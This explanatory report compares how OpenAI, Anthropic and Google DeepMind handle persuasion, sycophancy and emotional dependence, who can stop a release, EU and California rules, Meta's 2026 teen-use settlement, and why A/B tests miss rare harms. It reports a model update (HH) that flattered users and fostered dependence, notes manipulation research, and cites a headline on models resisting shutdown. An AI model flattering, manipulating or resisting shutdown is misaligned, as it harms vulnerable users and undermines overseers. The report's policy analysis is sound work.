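OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing HH. It said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

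Keeping the category would probably not have stopped HH, although the timing of the removal looks bad. OpenAI explained the removal mostly in terms of political manipulation and influence operations, whereas HH agreed with what its users already believed. OpenAI said it would keep studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effect on emotional well-being, but it set no threshold for them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the removal but also noted that persuasion is not always harmful. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for instance, had found that talking with a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories.

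A risk has to meet five criteria before OpenAI sets thresholds for it. The table shows how they apply to a biological weapon and to emotional dependence. OpenAI has not published such an assessment of dependence, so the last column is only one reading of the criteria.

| Criterion | Help with a biological weapon | Emotional dependence on a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: AI could cause severe harm this way | Yes | Yes, if harm to many separate users counts |
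| Measurable | Yes, by testing the model | Partly, by testing its replies |
| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or comparable economic damage | Yes | Only when added up across users |
| Net new: not possible with the tools of 2021 | Yes | Doubtful, because companion apps already existed |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Mostly no, because it builds up slowly and the company can change the model |

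Harm spread across many users could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If a model contributed to the death or grave injury of one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, that would be 9,000 people. But the criteria are better suited to a single disaster than to thousands of separate deaths and injuries, each with several causes.

The framework also leaves out most routine updates. It applies to a release with a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold, and to a smaller update only if the model has become unexpectedly more capable. It would not cover an update that made a model much more flattering but no better at chemistry.

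Anthropic's policy mentions manipulation only as part of the risk of sabotage. It recommends that developers show that their models lack the propensity to "deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". It also describes its thresholds as ones of "capability or usage", where usage means, for example, a company's reliance on an AI system for sensitive work, not the amount of time a person spends talking to a chatbot. Anthropic says that its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society address risks short of catastrophe.

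Google DeepMind comes closest to covering harm of this kind. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes its definition of the harmful manipulation level, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described this level as exploratory and explained how it studies the risk. Researchers randomly assign people to a condition without AI or to one of two conditions in which a model steers them, one explicit and one not. They measure people's attitudes before and after, and what people then do. They study both how well a model manipulates and how readily it tries.

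This method could detect some of the problems with companion chatbots. The definition is narrower, because "misuse" suggests someone, such as a propagandist, using the model against other people. An app that makes its own users feel guilty for leaving would not clearly fit, unless Google counted the app's maker as misusing the model.

### Who can stop a release

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors can pursue a public purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit still controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, reviewed the change and set conditions for not objecting to it. OpenAI signed the terms with the California Attorney General (2025), and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists closely matching terms. Both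 sets of terms strengthen the Safety and Security Committee, a group of the nonprofit's directors.

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the company's directors. The table compares these bodies with the two that carry out the safety frameworks.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can stop | Known to have stopped a release? |
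|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Nothing by itself | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Any release, on safety grounds | No |
| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | The policy does not say | Decisions that need the officer's approval | No |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Decisions to go ahead that depend heavily on a comparison with rivals | No |

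The lack of known cases is hard to interpret. A committee might have demanded extra safeguards in private, or managers might have withdrawn a model because they expected an objection. Without a known case, outsiders cannot tell whether any of these bodies would stop a popular product.

OpenAI's committee has the broadest formal power. It can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". It could therefore block a model for being sycophantic or encouraging dependence, although the Preparedness Framework covers neither. California's terms also commit OpenAI to reducing risks "to teens and others", which suggests that safety here covers more than catastrophes.

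The terms also require the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. Directors may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". For example, if a new version of ChatGPT would raise daily use by 2% but also make more users dependent on it, a director could not argue that the revenue from the extra use outweighs the harm.

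There are two ways around the rule that forbids directors to weigh profit when deciding safety issues. The first is to treat a problem as one of product quality, which the rule does not cover. The terms do not specify who decides what counts as a safety issue. OpenAI treated its testers' doubts about HH as subjective, though it has since promised that such faults can block a launch. The second is to argue that growth serves the mission, since a chatbot can benefit humanity only if people use it. The terms cannot prevent a director from believing that popularity is good for the world.

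The rule also binds directors but not the product managers who choose between versions. The committee may never hear about a fault that managers consider minor. Even the Safety Advisory Group's review of the voice model GPT-Live did not cover emotional reliance.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get. By October 2026 the nonprofit needed at least one other director who was not also on the company's board. The remaining nonprofit directors may all serve on both boards, so the people who would have to overrule the company may largely be the people who run it. California requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties.

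In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A board resolution had given the committee its main powers in September 2024, so it could have acted on HH seven months later. Weissman's criticism fairly describes the record until then, but the new terms add some outside pressure. California's attorney general can meet members of the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior company staff every quarter, and can take disputes over the terms to court in San Francisco.

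Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has indirect power. Anthropic says it created the Trust because the law allows directors of a public benefit corporation to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors. Anthropic says the trustees also advise the board and management. Anthropic must brief them regularly on its risk assessments. They can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and they must approve the reviewers.

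The Trust's influence over the board is weaker than it first appears. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described the position in October, before the company's shares began trading. The Trust could elect four of seven directors, but one of its seats was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke any tie, so his side would have won if the two groups had disagreed. The directors chosen by the Trust need not vote together, and the agreement that governs the Trust is not public.

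Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the share filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and argues that the Trust looks like a sound governance body but not one focused on AI safety. ABC News (2026) reported in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the filing gives the company "wiggle room" in its public commitment, just as shareholders will begin to expect profits.

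The responsible scaling officer is more closely involved in individual decisions. Under the policy, relevant decisions about developing or releasing models need the officer's approval, which the officer could in principle refuse. The policy does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and if a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one board member must receive it.

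### What the labs say about engagement

The frameworks leave sycophancy and dependence to other policies. In its August 2025 post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI accepted return visits, but not time spent, as a measure of success. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long conversations. The Code Orange memo two months later set a goal of 5% more daily active users. This did not contradict the policy, because OpenAI could press its staff to bring people back every day and still keep a promise not to maximise the time they spent.

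OpenAI repeated the promise in January 2026, when it announced plans to show advertisements in ChatGPT. In its advertising principles, the company says that it does not optimise for time spent and that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. It also says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it does not sell users' data to advertisers.

Even if advertisements stay out of the answers, a company still has a commercial reason to prolong conversations, because each extra message is another chance to show an advertisement. A user who needs three attempts to get a useful reply may therefore bring in more money than one who needs only one. Bing's revenue per user rose for a similar reason when a bug worsened its search results. OpenAI now has something to gain by breaking its promise, which makes the promise more important.

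Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. The version published in January 2026 says that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement with it or reliance on it when this does not serve them. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to. Reliance is acceptable if the person would approve of it on reflection, as when someone asks for code without wanting to learn to write it.

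The constitution draws a distinction that retention cannot measure, but it guides only Claude's training and behavior. It sets no maximum level of reliance above which Anthropic must withhold a model, and no rule for how managers should choose between two versions when users prefer the more flattering one.

These statements may still have legal force, since the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 mainly accuse it of misleading the public about safety. If a company promised not to maximise the time users spend on its product, and internal documents showed that it then did so, a state could use the promise as evidence.

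### When a rival moves first

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own requirements if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the situation, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other company's. The reasoning is that withholding a capability achieves little if anyone can get it elsewhere.

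Fortune reported criticism of this clause too. Its conditions would prevent some abuses, such as secretly weakening safeguards, but they make the least careful company the reference point. To use invented figures, if OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of misuse attempts and a rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could in principle relax its own to 60% and still be more protective than the rival, though it would also have to show that the change added no meaningful risk. The clause applies only to the three areas with thresholds, so OpenAI could not use it to excuse a sycophantic model by pointing to a competitor's, but the framework requires no safeguards against sycophancy anyway.

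Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It had described the previous version (2025) as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the original policy obliged the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new version (Anthropic, 2026) separates what the company will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter standards are in the second group, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

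It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models capable of automating AI research:

- if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe
- if all competitors with such models can make that case, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

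In a third situation, where one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay. It does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when commercial pressure to continue would be strongest.

Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the world faces the combined risk from all developers. If that company stops while others continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Whether this is right depends on how much a pause would increase the risk from everyone else. Suppose a careful lab's models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rivals' models have a 3% chance, for a total of about 4%. If a pause removes the lab's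 1% but raises the rivals' risk to 3.5%, because customers and researchers move to them, the total still falls, but if it raises their risk to 4.5%, the total rises. In its policy, Anthropic says only that a pause "could" have this effect and acknowledges that the situation it describes had not yet arisen.

The change also affects how much AI companies trust one another to pause. GovAI raises the concern that other labs will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A company has less reason to pause if it expects its rivals to continue, and each company that drops its commitment to pause makes that expectation more reasonable.

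Anthropic added a check on its use of this argument. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report, not just the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer. This gives the Trust a veto over the decisions in which competition is most likely to influence a judgement about safety. Management still makes the initial judgement about whether the comparison played a major part.

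*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Amodei pushed back the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

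The delay shows that Anthropic can slow down without a rule requiring it to, although Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that the company would not slow its development by itself. In its current policy, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in situations its commitments do not cover. But Amodei presented the delay as a proactive decision rather than a response to an incident, and Nolan does not report any role for the Trust or the responsible scaling officer. A chief executive who can order a delay voluntarily can also end it or decide against another one.

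The delay also did not test what Anthropic would do if holding back a release would seriously hurt its business. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning's trading and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend.

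In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should slow down but that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Some safety researchers who have broken with Anthropic say it has pushed the industry towards AI that builds its own successors.

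Amodei now wants legislation to impose some of these limits on every company. His proposals include giving outside evaluators access similar to employees' and making a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. At least among the companies it covers, a law would address the objection that a careful company just loses its place to a careless one.

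### What the EU code and SB 53 add

Two sets of rules already make parts of these voluntary policies mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

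OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 in response to both. It lists four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. The last comes from the EU code and brings back a subject that OpenAI had removed from its own framework a year earlier. According to Fortune's 2025 report, some members of the European Parliament had complained while officials were drafting the code that testing for threats to democracy was becoming optional.

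OpenAI has so far done little with the new category of harmful manipulation. It describes three tiers of increasing danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but sets none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release may handle such risks better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence operations, since a campaign of fake accounts becomes visible only when someone runs it. But it suits sycophancy poorly, because staff can test for that before a launch, as OpenAI has done since 2025.

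The category covers campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy, not a chatbot that makes a lonely user more dependent. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk is a further obstacle. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". A chatbot that contributed to 9,000 deaths would not meet that threshold if each death were a separate incident. The AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly, to include serious effects on public health, so a European regulator could argue that widespread dependence qualifies.

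California's SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to ignore its own published rules, but the company still writes most of them. The legal duty may also cover less than the company's voluntary policy. OpenAI says it meets the law through its governance framework, not its Preparedness Framework, which it says sometimes goes further than the law requires. Anthropic also addresses the law's requirements in documents separate from its voluntary policy. A lab could therefore break a promise in its better-known safety policy without necessarily breaching SB 53.

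Neither set of rules specifies how a company should weigh a rise in retention against harm to ordinary users. Social media companies have faced legal pressure to weigh the two through lawsuits instead, including the one that led to outside auditing of Meta.

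## Meta's 2026 settlement: time limits and an outside auditor

Until 2026, Meta mostly decided for itself how much teenage use it was willing to lose for safety. On 26 August 2026, it agreed to a consent judgment, which is a settlement that a court enters as its own order. The judgment limits how long teenagers can spend on Instagram and Facebook. Most of its terms last ten years, and Meta must follow them even if it forecasts a loss of users.

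### From two verdicts to a settlement

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta in the young woman's lawsuit in which Zuckerberg had testified. The same month, a jury in Santa Fe, New Mexico, found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and ordered Meta to pay $375 million. A judge added $567 million in August after ruling that Meta had created a "public nuisance" (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

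The next trial opened in Oakland on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of building features that drove compulsive use by children and of misleading families about the risks. Meta settled in the second week. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). The two sides told the court that their lawyers and technical experts had been negotiating for more than two years (Oregon Department of Justice, *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment*, 2026). The judge approved the consent judgment the day they filed it (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026).

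The settlement covers every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas. Texas made its own agreement with Meta, and AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the possible total for both at about $18 billion. Meta must pay about $12 billion of the roughly $17 billion main settlement over ten years, and whether it owes the rest depends on its competitors. Gioino puts the settlement at about 1% of Meta's market value, and the child advocacy group Fairplay told her that the penalties were too small to change how Meta pursues young users. If Fairplay is right, the settlement's limits on use matter more than the money.

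### Two hours a day

EFF (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the settlement, quotes and summarises its main provisions. The following apply by default to users under 18:

| Measure | What Meta must do |
|---|---|
| Daily limit | Allow two hours a day in total across Instagram and Facebook |
| Night block | Close both apps from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Pauses | Interrupt use after 60 and 90 minutes in a day, and show a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use |
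| Notifications | Send none from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours |

The time limits have two main exemptions. Teenagers can still send messages during the night block, and video or audio at least 22 minutes long does not count towards the two-hour limit. Meta cannot artificially lengthen short clips to qualify for the second exemption.

Only a parent can switch off a teenager's daily limit, and only after linking their two accounts, whereas TikTok's users could switch off their own limit with a four-digit code. Meta must also use signals such as device identifiers and phone numbers to look for second accounts.

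To see which product metrics such a limit affects, suppose ten teenagers use Instagram every day. Six spend 40 minutes a day on it, two spend 100 minutes, one spends three hours and one spends five.

| Rule (invented figures) | Average minutes a day | Change | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 92 | – | 10 |
| Two-hour limit | 68 | −26% | 10 |
| One-hour limit | 48 | −48% | 10 |

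The two-hour limit affects only two of the ten teenagers, but it cuts average use by a quarter. The number of daily active users stays the same, so Meta could obey the judgment fully and still reward its staff for bringing every teenager back each day. It could also make up the lost time with lighter users. If the six who spend 40 minutes spent 80 instead, the average would return to 92. The limit protects the heaviest users, who are probably at most risk, but it leaves Meta free to pursue engagement below two hours.

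The pauses are a weaker measure. Fairplay doubts that nudging teenagers to take breaks will work, and Instagram's Take a Break reminder supports that doubt. Teenagers could swipe the reminder away even after Meta made it a default, as Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026) note in *You only get like two hours of alcohol*.

EFF objects to the limits for a different reason. It says teenagers use social media for research, schoolwork and activism as well as for fun, and some have jobs during the hours when the apps are available. EFF would rather give people of all ages good tools for setting their own limits. The best evidence against this approach comes from Meta's own figures, which show that very few teenagers turned on the optional tools it offered before.

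EFF's objection to how a teenager gets an exemption is stronger. A parent who lifts the limit also receives the usernames of everyone the teenager is connected to or exchanges messages with. That may be acceptable in a happy family, but a teenager with an abusive parent has to either accept the limit or give up their privacy.

### Accuracy targets for age checks

Like Instagram's private accounts, these limits do not protect teenagers who are registered as adults. Under the settlement, Meta can no longer rely on the birth date users enter. Within a year, it must check the age of every user in the participating states and sort them into adults, teenagers and children under 13. It must delete the accounts of those under 13. Meta can buy an age-checking method from another company or use its own. According to Fortune (2026), Meta says it already combines clues from images with its analysis of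 text and interactions.

The judgment sets a maximum rate of false positives, which here means minors whom a method classes as adults:

| Method | Deadline | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought from another company | One year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own | One year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own | Two years | 5% | 10% |

Most of the AI companies' policies on emotional dependence lack safety thresholds like these. Each threshold has a number, a deadline and a defined group of people, and Meta must test its methods every year. The parties agreed on the numbers before anyone knew how much use Meta would lose by meeting them, so a disappointing growth forecast is no reason to relax them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that the figures broadly follow those in state laws but don't match them exactly.

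Even Arturo Béjar, who had testified against Meta the week before, called this part of the settlement "reasonably good". He told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips that Meta "should be measured on effectiveness, not effort" and that the age checks had goals and independent testing.

However, the figures leave out "method circumvention". Suppose a method bought from a vendor checks 1,000 14-year-olds. It wrongly classifies 30 as adults, and another 50 fool it, perhaps by drawing on facial hair, a trick Gioino mentions. Eighty now have adult accounts, but the official error rate is 3%, so the method meets the standard. Meta must discourage such tricks, for instance by limiting attempts, and must recheck people whose later behaviour suggests they got round the test. The judgment sets no maximum for how many people can fool the method.

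The settlement also sets no limit on the opposite mistake, classing adults as teenagers. A face scan can only estimate age, so Meta has to choose a cut-off. If it required people to look at least 25, few 15-year-olds would pass, but many 20-year-olds would fail and have to appeal. EFF criticises the settlement for showing so little concern for these adults. Meta's commercial interest gives them some protection, because adults it wrongly restricts to two hours are likely to use its apps less. It also gives Meta a reason to let through as many doubtful cases as the targets allow.

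Privacy is the harder problem because Meta has to assess everyone to find the teenagers, which EFF says threatens anonymity online. New users whose age Meta has not checked after 14 days get teenage restrictions, although those who say they are adults get a separate set of protections. Meta must delete data it collected only to check someone's age, but within "a reasonable period of time", which the judgment does not define. The Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, welcomed the new choices for families but shared the worry about invasive checks. Stricter deletion rules would reduce the loss of privacy, but any rule that applies only to teenagers would still cause some.

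It is too early to judge the results. The first payment to the states was due by 26 September 2026, 30 days after the settlement took effect, according to PPC Land. Meta has until late December 2026 to offer teenagers a chronological feed of posts from friends and accounts they follow. Counting from the date the settlement took effect, the first accuracy targets are due in late August 2027 and the last a year later.

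### Stricter limits if rivals accept them

Meta must keep the two-hour limit whatever other companies do. Stricter limits take effect only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under "substantively equivalent obligations" and take on comparable payments. These companies can meet the condition by settling with the states, becoming subject to equivalent laws, or verifiably complying on a voluntary basis. The night block would then run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the daily limit would drop to one hour, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta would also owe the states the remaining $5 billion or so.

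Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. Meta published an open letter the same day urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules. Anthropic makes a similar argument against pausing alone, and the argument is convenient for both companies. Meta would lose less ground to TikTok if TikTok also had to cut teenagers off after two hours. The argument may still be correct, and Meta's settlement addresses it better than Anthropic's policy does, because the basic limits apply even if no competitor adopts them.

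The states now have a financial reason to pursue the other companies. California is guaranteed about $154 million a year, or $1.5 billion in total, and could receive up to $2.2 billion, so about $660 million depends on what those companies do. The condition applies to each state separately. A state that meets it late still collects the instalments it missed, but one that doesn't meet it within the ten years gets none of the extra money.

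EFF fears that this will spread age checks across the internet. Kelly Stonelake, the former Meta employee, told Bansal and Hendrix that it could give Meta leverage over its competitors, but could also create something close to a national baseline for how platforms treat children.

Meta could return to the looser limits if a new app worked much like the existing platforms, had at least 5 million teenage users and kept users on it for at least 30 minutes a day, for four months in a row. Because AI chatbots do not count as such an app, Meta cannot cite their popularity as grounds for loosening the limits, and the stricter limits can begin without any chatbot company accepting a limit of its own. A teenager who has used up an hour on Instagram could then spend the rest of the evening with an AI companion.

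New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino that his state had secured a direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors, along with stronger safeguards against adults who target children in private messages. He had hoped the national settlement would match these protections, but he still called it historic.

### The auditor

The settlement also provides for an independent auditor with real means of checking compliance, which New Mexico could not get from Meta. Swift (2026) reports in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* that Meta whistleblowers and others regard the auditor as a key element of the deal.

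Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor, so Meta can reject a candidate it considers hostile. The auditor can question staff and see any non-privileged information reasonably relevant to the terms, including raw data, internal documents and messages. The data include how teenagers respond to the pauses, how well Meta detects second accounts, and how often teenagers see inappropriate content.

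The auditor reports to the committee and can take concerns to it directly. If the auditor finds a "material weakness", Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. Otherwise the auditor's recommendations are "non-binding", and the auditor cannot stop Meta from launching a feature. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the courts keep the power to enforce the judgments, and a state can sue without delay if it believes a threat to public health or safety requires immediate action.

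Such access would have helped in 2021, when Adam Mosseri publicised how many teenagers kept their Take a Break reminders on but not how few had set one. An auditor with the raw data could have noticed the omission immediately, but the public learned of it from court documents years later. The settlement also prohibits Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features.

Parents may not see those data, though. Jeff Allen, co-founder of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents then could not judge for themselves how likely Instagram is to put their child in touch with someone dangerous. JURIST reports that there will be public summaries, which would partly address this, but their value depends on which numbers they contain. A summary that gave only a figure like Mosseri's would be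 accurate but would not help parents judge that risk. The audits may also end too early, since Gioino reports that they last five years, half as long as most of the limits.

### Who defines harm

Several critics say the settlement does more to limit how long teenagers use Meta's apps than to change how the apps affect them. It does not address infinite scroll. The chronological feed is optional, and so is turning off autoplay. Fairplay wanted Meta to turn off recommendation algorithms for teenagers by default, and EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) calls for further action on the data practices behind the harm.

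Defenders reply that a settlement is a compromise. Calvert (2026) writes in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied with one. Phillip Yannella, a privacy lawyer, told Gioino that critics should not dismiss the protections for being imperfect, since they did not exist the day before. That is a fair defence of the states' decision to settle, but it does not answer Béjar's more specific complaint that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm".

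The text supports him. It defines inappropriate content as what Meta's own Community Standards prohibit in categories such as self-harm, eating disorders and graphic violence. Meta must regularly evaluate the prevalence of such content among teenagers. If Meta narrowed its definition of promoting an eating disorder, the measured prevalence could fall while teenagers kept seeing the same posts. Meta has promised to maintain and improve its existing protections, but that promise is much harder to check than a 3% error rate.

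Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful material within six hours. In Béjar's terms, this target measures effort, because Meta could answer every report on time without reducing the number of teenagers who have something to report. He wants an independent party to measure the harm that young people say they experience, and he wants Meta to be required to reduce it.

EFF fears that the states will use their enforcement power over the content rules to press Meta to hide posts about abortion, sexuality and sexual health from teenagers. Letting an attorney general write the definitions instead of Meta would give the states more power to do this. Asking teenagers what has upset or harmed them would mean that neither Meta nor the states decide the definition alone, though someone would still have to decide which of the teenagers' answers Meta must act on.

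## Whether safety can be measured independently of growth

Béjar's two demands, that an outsider measure harm and that Meta have to reduce it, are separate, because an outsider can measure harm without having any power over the company. In all, a safety measure can be independent of growth in four ways:

| What is independent | Requirement | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The measure | It does not improve just because people use or like the product more | OpenAI trained HH on thumbs ratings and then used them to judge it |
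| The data | They do not come only from the company | Instagram publicised how many teenagers kept their break reminders on, but not how few had set one |
| The people | Those who measure safety do not answer to the growth team | The head of ChatGPT, whose product was supposed to grow, oversaw the HH update |
| The decision | A bad result can stop a release | OpenAI launched HH despite its expert testers' doubts |

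The auditor in Meta's settlement, for example, does not answer to Meta's growth team and can see raw data, but cannot stop a launch.

Safety is harder to measure independently of growth than it looks, because a company usually measures harm among the people who still use its product. Suppose 100,000 people try a colder chatbot, 70 of them show signs of psychosis, and 35 of those 70 stop using it. Prevalence among the remaining users falls from 0.07% to 0.035%, although nobody has recovered. The company can avoid part of this error by counting everyone it assigned to that version, but someone would still have to ask the 35 who left what happened to them.

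### Why rare harms escape A/B tests

The number of users an A/B test needs depends on how common the outcome is and how small a change matters. A standard approximation for each group is:

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

*p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of *d* (its power). If the versions do not differ, it has a 5% chance of reporting a difference (its significance level). The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7, rounded up. The 2 accounts for chance variation in both groups, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power.

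To detect a half-percentage-point change in a 50% return rate, a company needs 16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.005², or 160,000 users per group. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting a rise in that share to 0.10% takes about 150,000 users per group, but detecting a rise to 0.077% takes 2.4 million. A test with 160,000 users per group would have about an 11% chance of detecting the smaller rise. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, so that rise would mean another 70,000 people a week showing possible signs.

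These figures assume that the company can recognise every case. Suppose instead that its detector flags 90% of real cases (90% sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (99% specificity). Among a million users, it would flag 630 of the 700 real cases and 9,993 of the other 999,300 people. Only about 6% of its 10,623 alarms would be correct. This detector would flag 15 times the share of users that OpenAI reported, so OpenAI's own system must be much more specific, or OpenAI must correct for false alarms.

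False alarms also make a change harder to see, because both groups have the same number on average but the actual counts vary by chance.

| Change in the harm | Users per group if every case is recognised | Users per group with this detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% to 0.10% | 150,000 | 2.4 million |
| 0.07% to 0.077% | 2.4 million | 43 million |

A company also needs a lot of data to measure its detector's false-alarm rate. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a language model that reads a conversation as it develops and judges whether the user is forming a one-sided attachment. The researchers tested it at three levels of sensitivity on 30 artificial dialogues, which is enough to show that the idea is feasible. But even if a detector raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary conversations, its true false-alarm rate could still be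 almost 10%. Showing that the rate is below 0.07% would take more than 4,000 ordinary conversations without a false alarm.

OpenAI can run a test with millions of users, since 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users is 10 million people, but a start-up with a million users cannot. At either company, a one-week test may also miss a delusion that builds up over three weeks.

Companies can avoid the need for very large samples by testing replies to difficult conversations, as OpenAI does before launch. If the old version of a model replies badly in 20% of them, about 1,100 conversations per version are enough to detect a rise to 25% in the new one. The result depends on how closely the conversations resemble real ones, and it does not show how many users will be harmed.

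### Making the company prove that harm has not risen

In an ordinary A/B test, a new version passes unless the data show that it is worse. In a non-inferiority test, like Spotify's guardrail rule, the new version is presumed to be worse by at least a set margin unless the company shows otherwise. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a cheaper or gentler drug is not much less effective than the standard one.

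Staff calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true change. The new version passes only if the whole range is below the margin. In the invented results below, the margin is 0.01 percentage points and the old version harms 0.070% of users.

| Users per group | Harm with the new version | Plausible change, points | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
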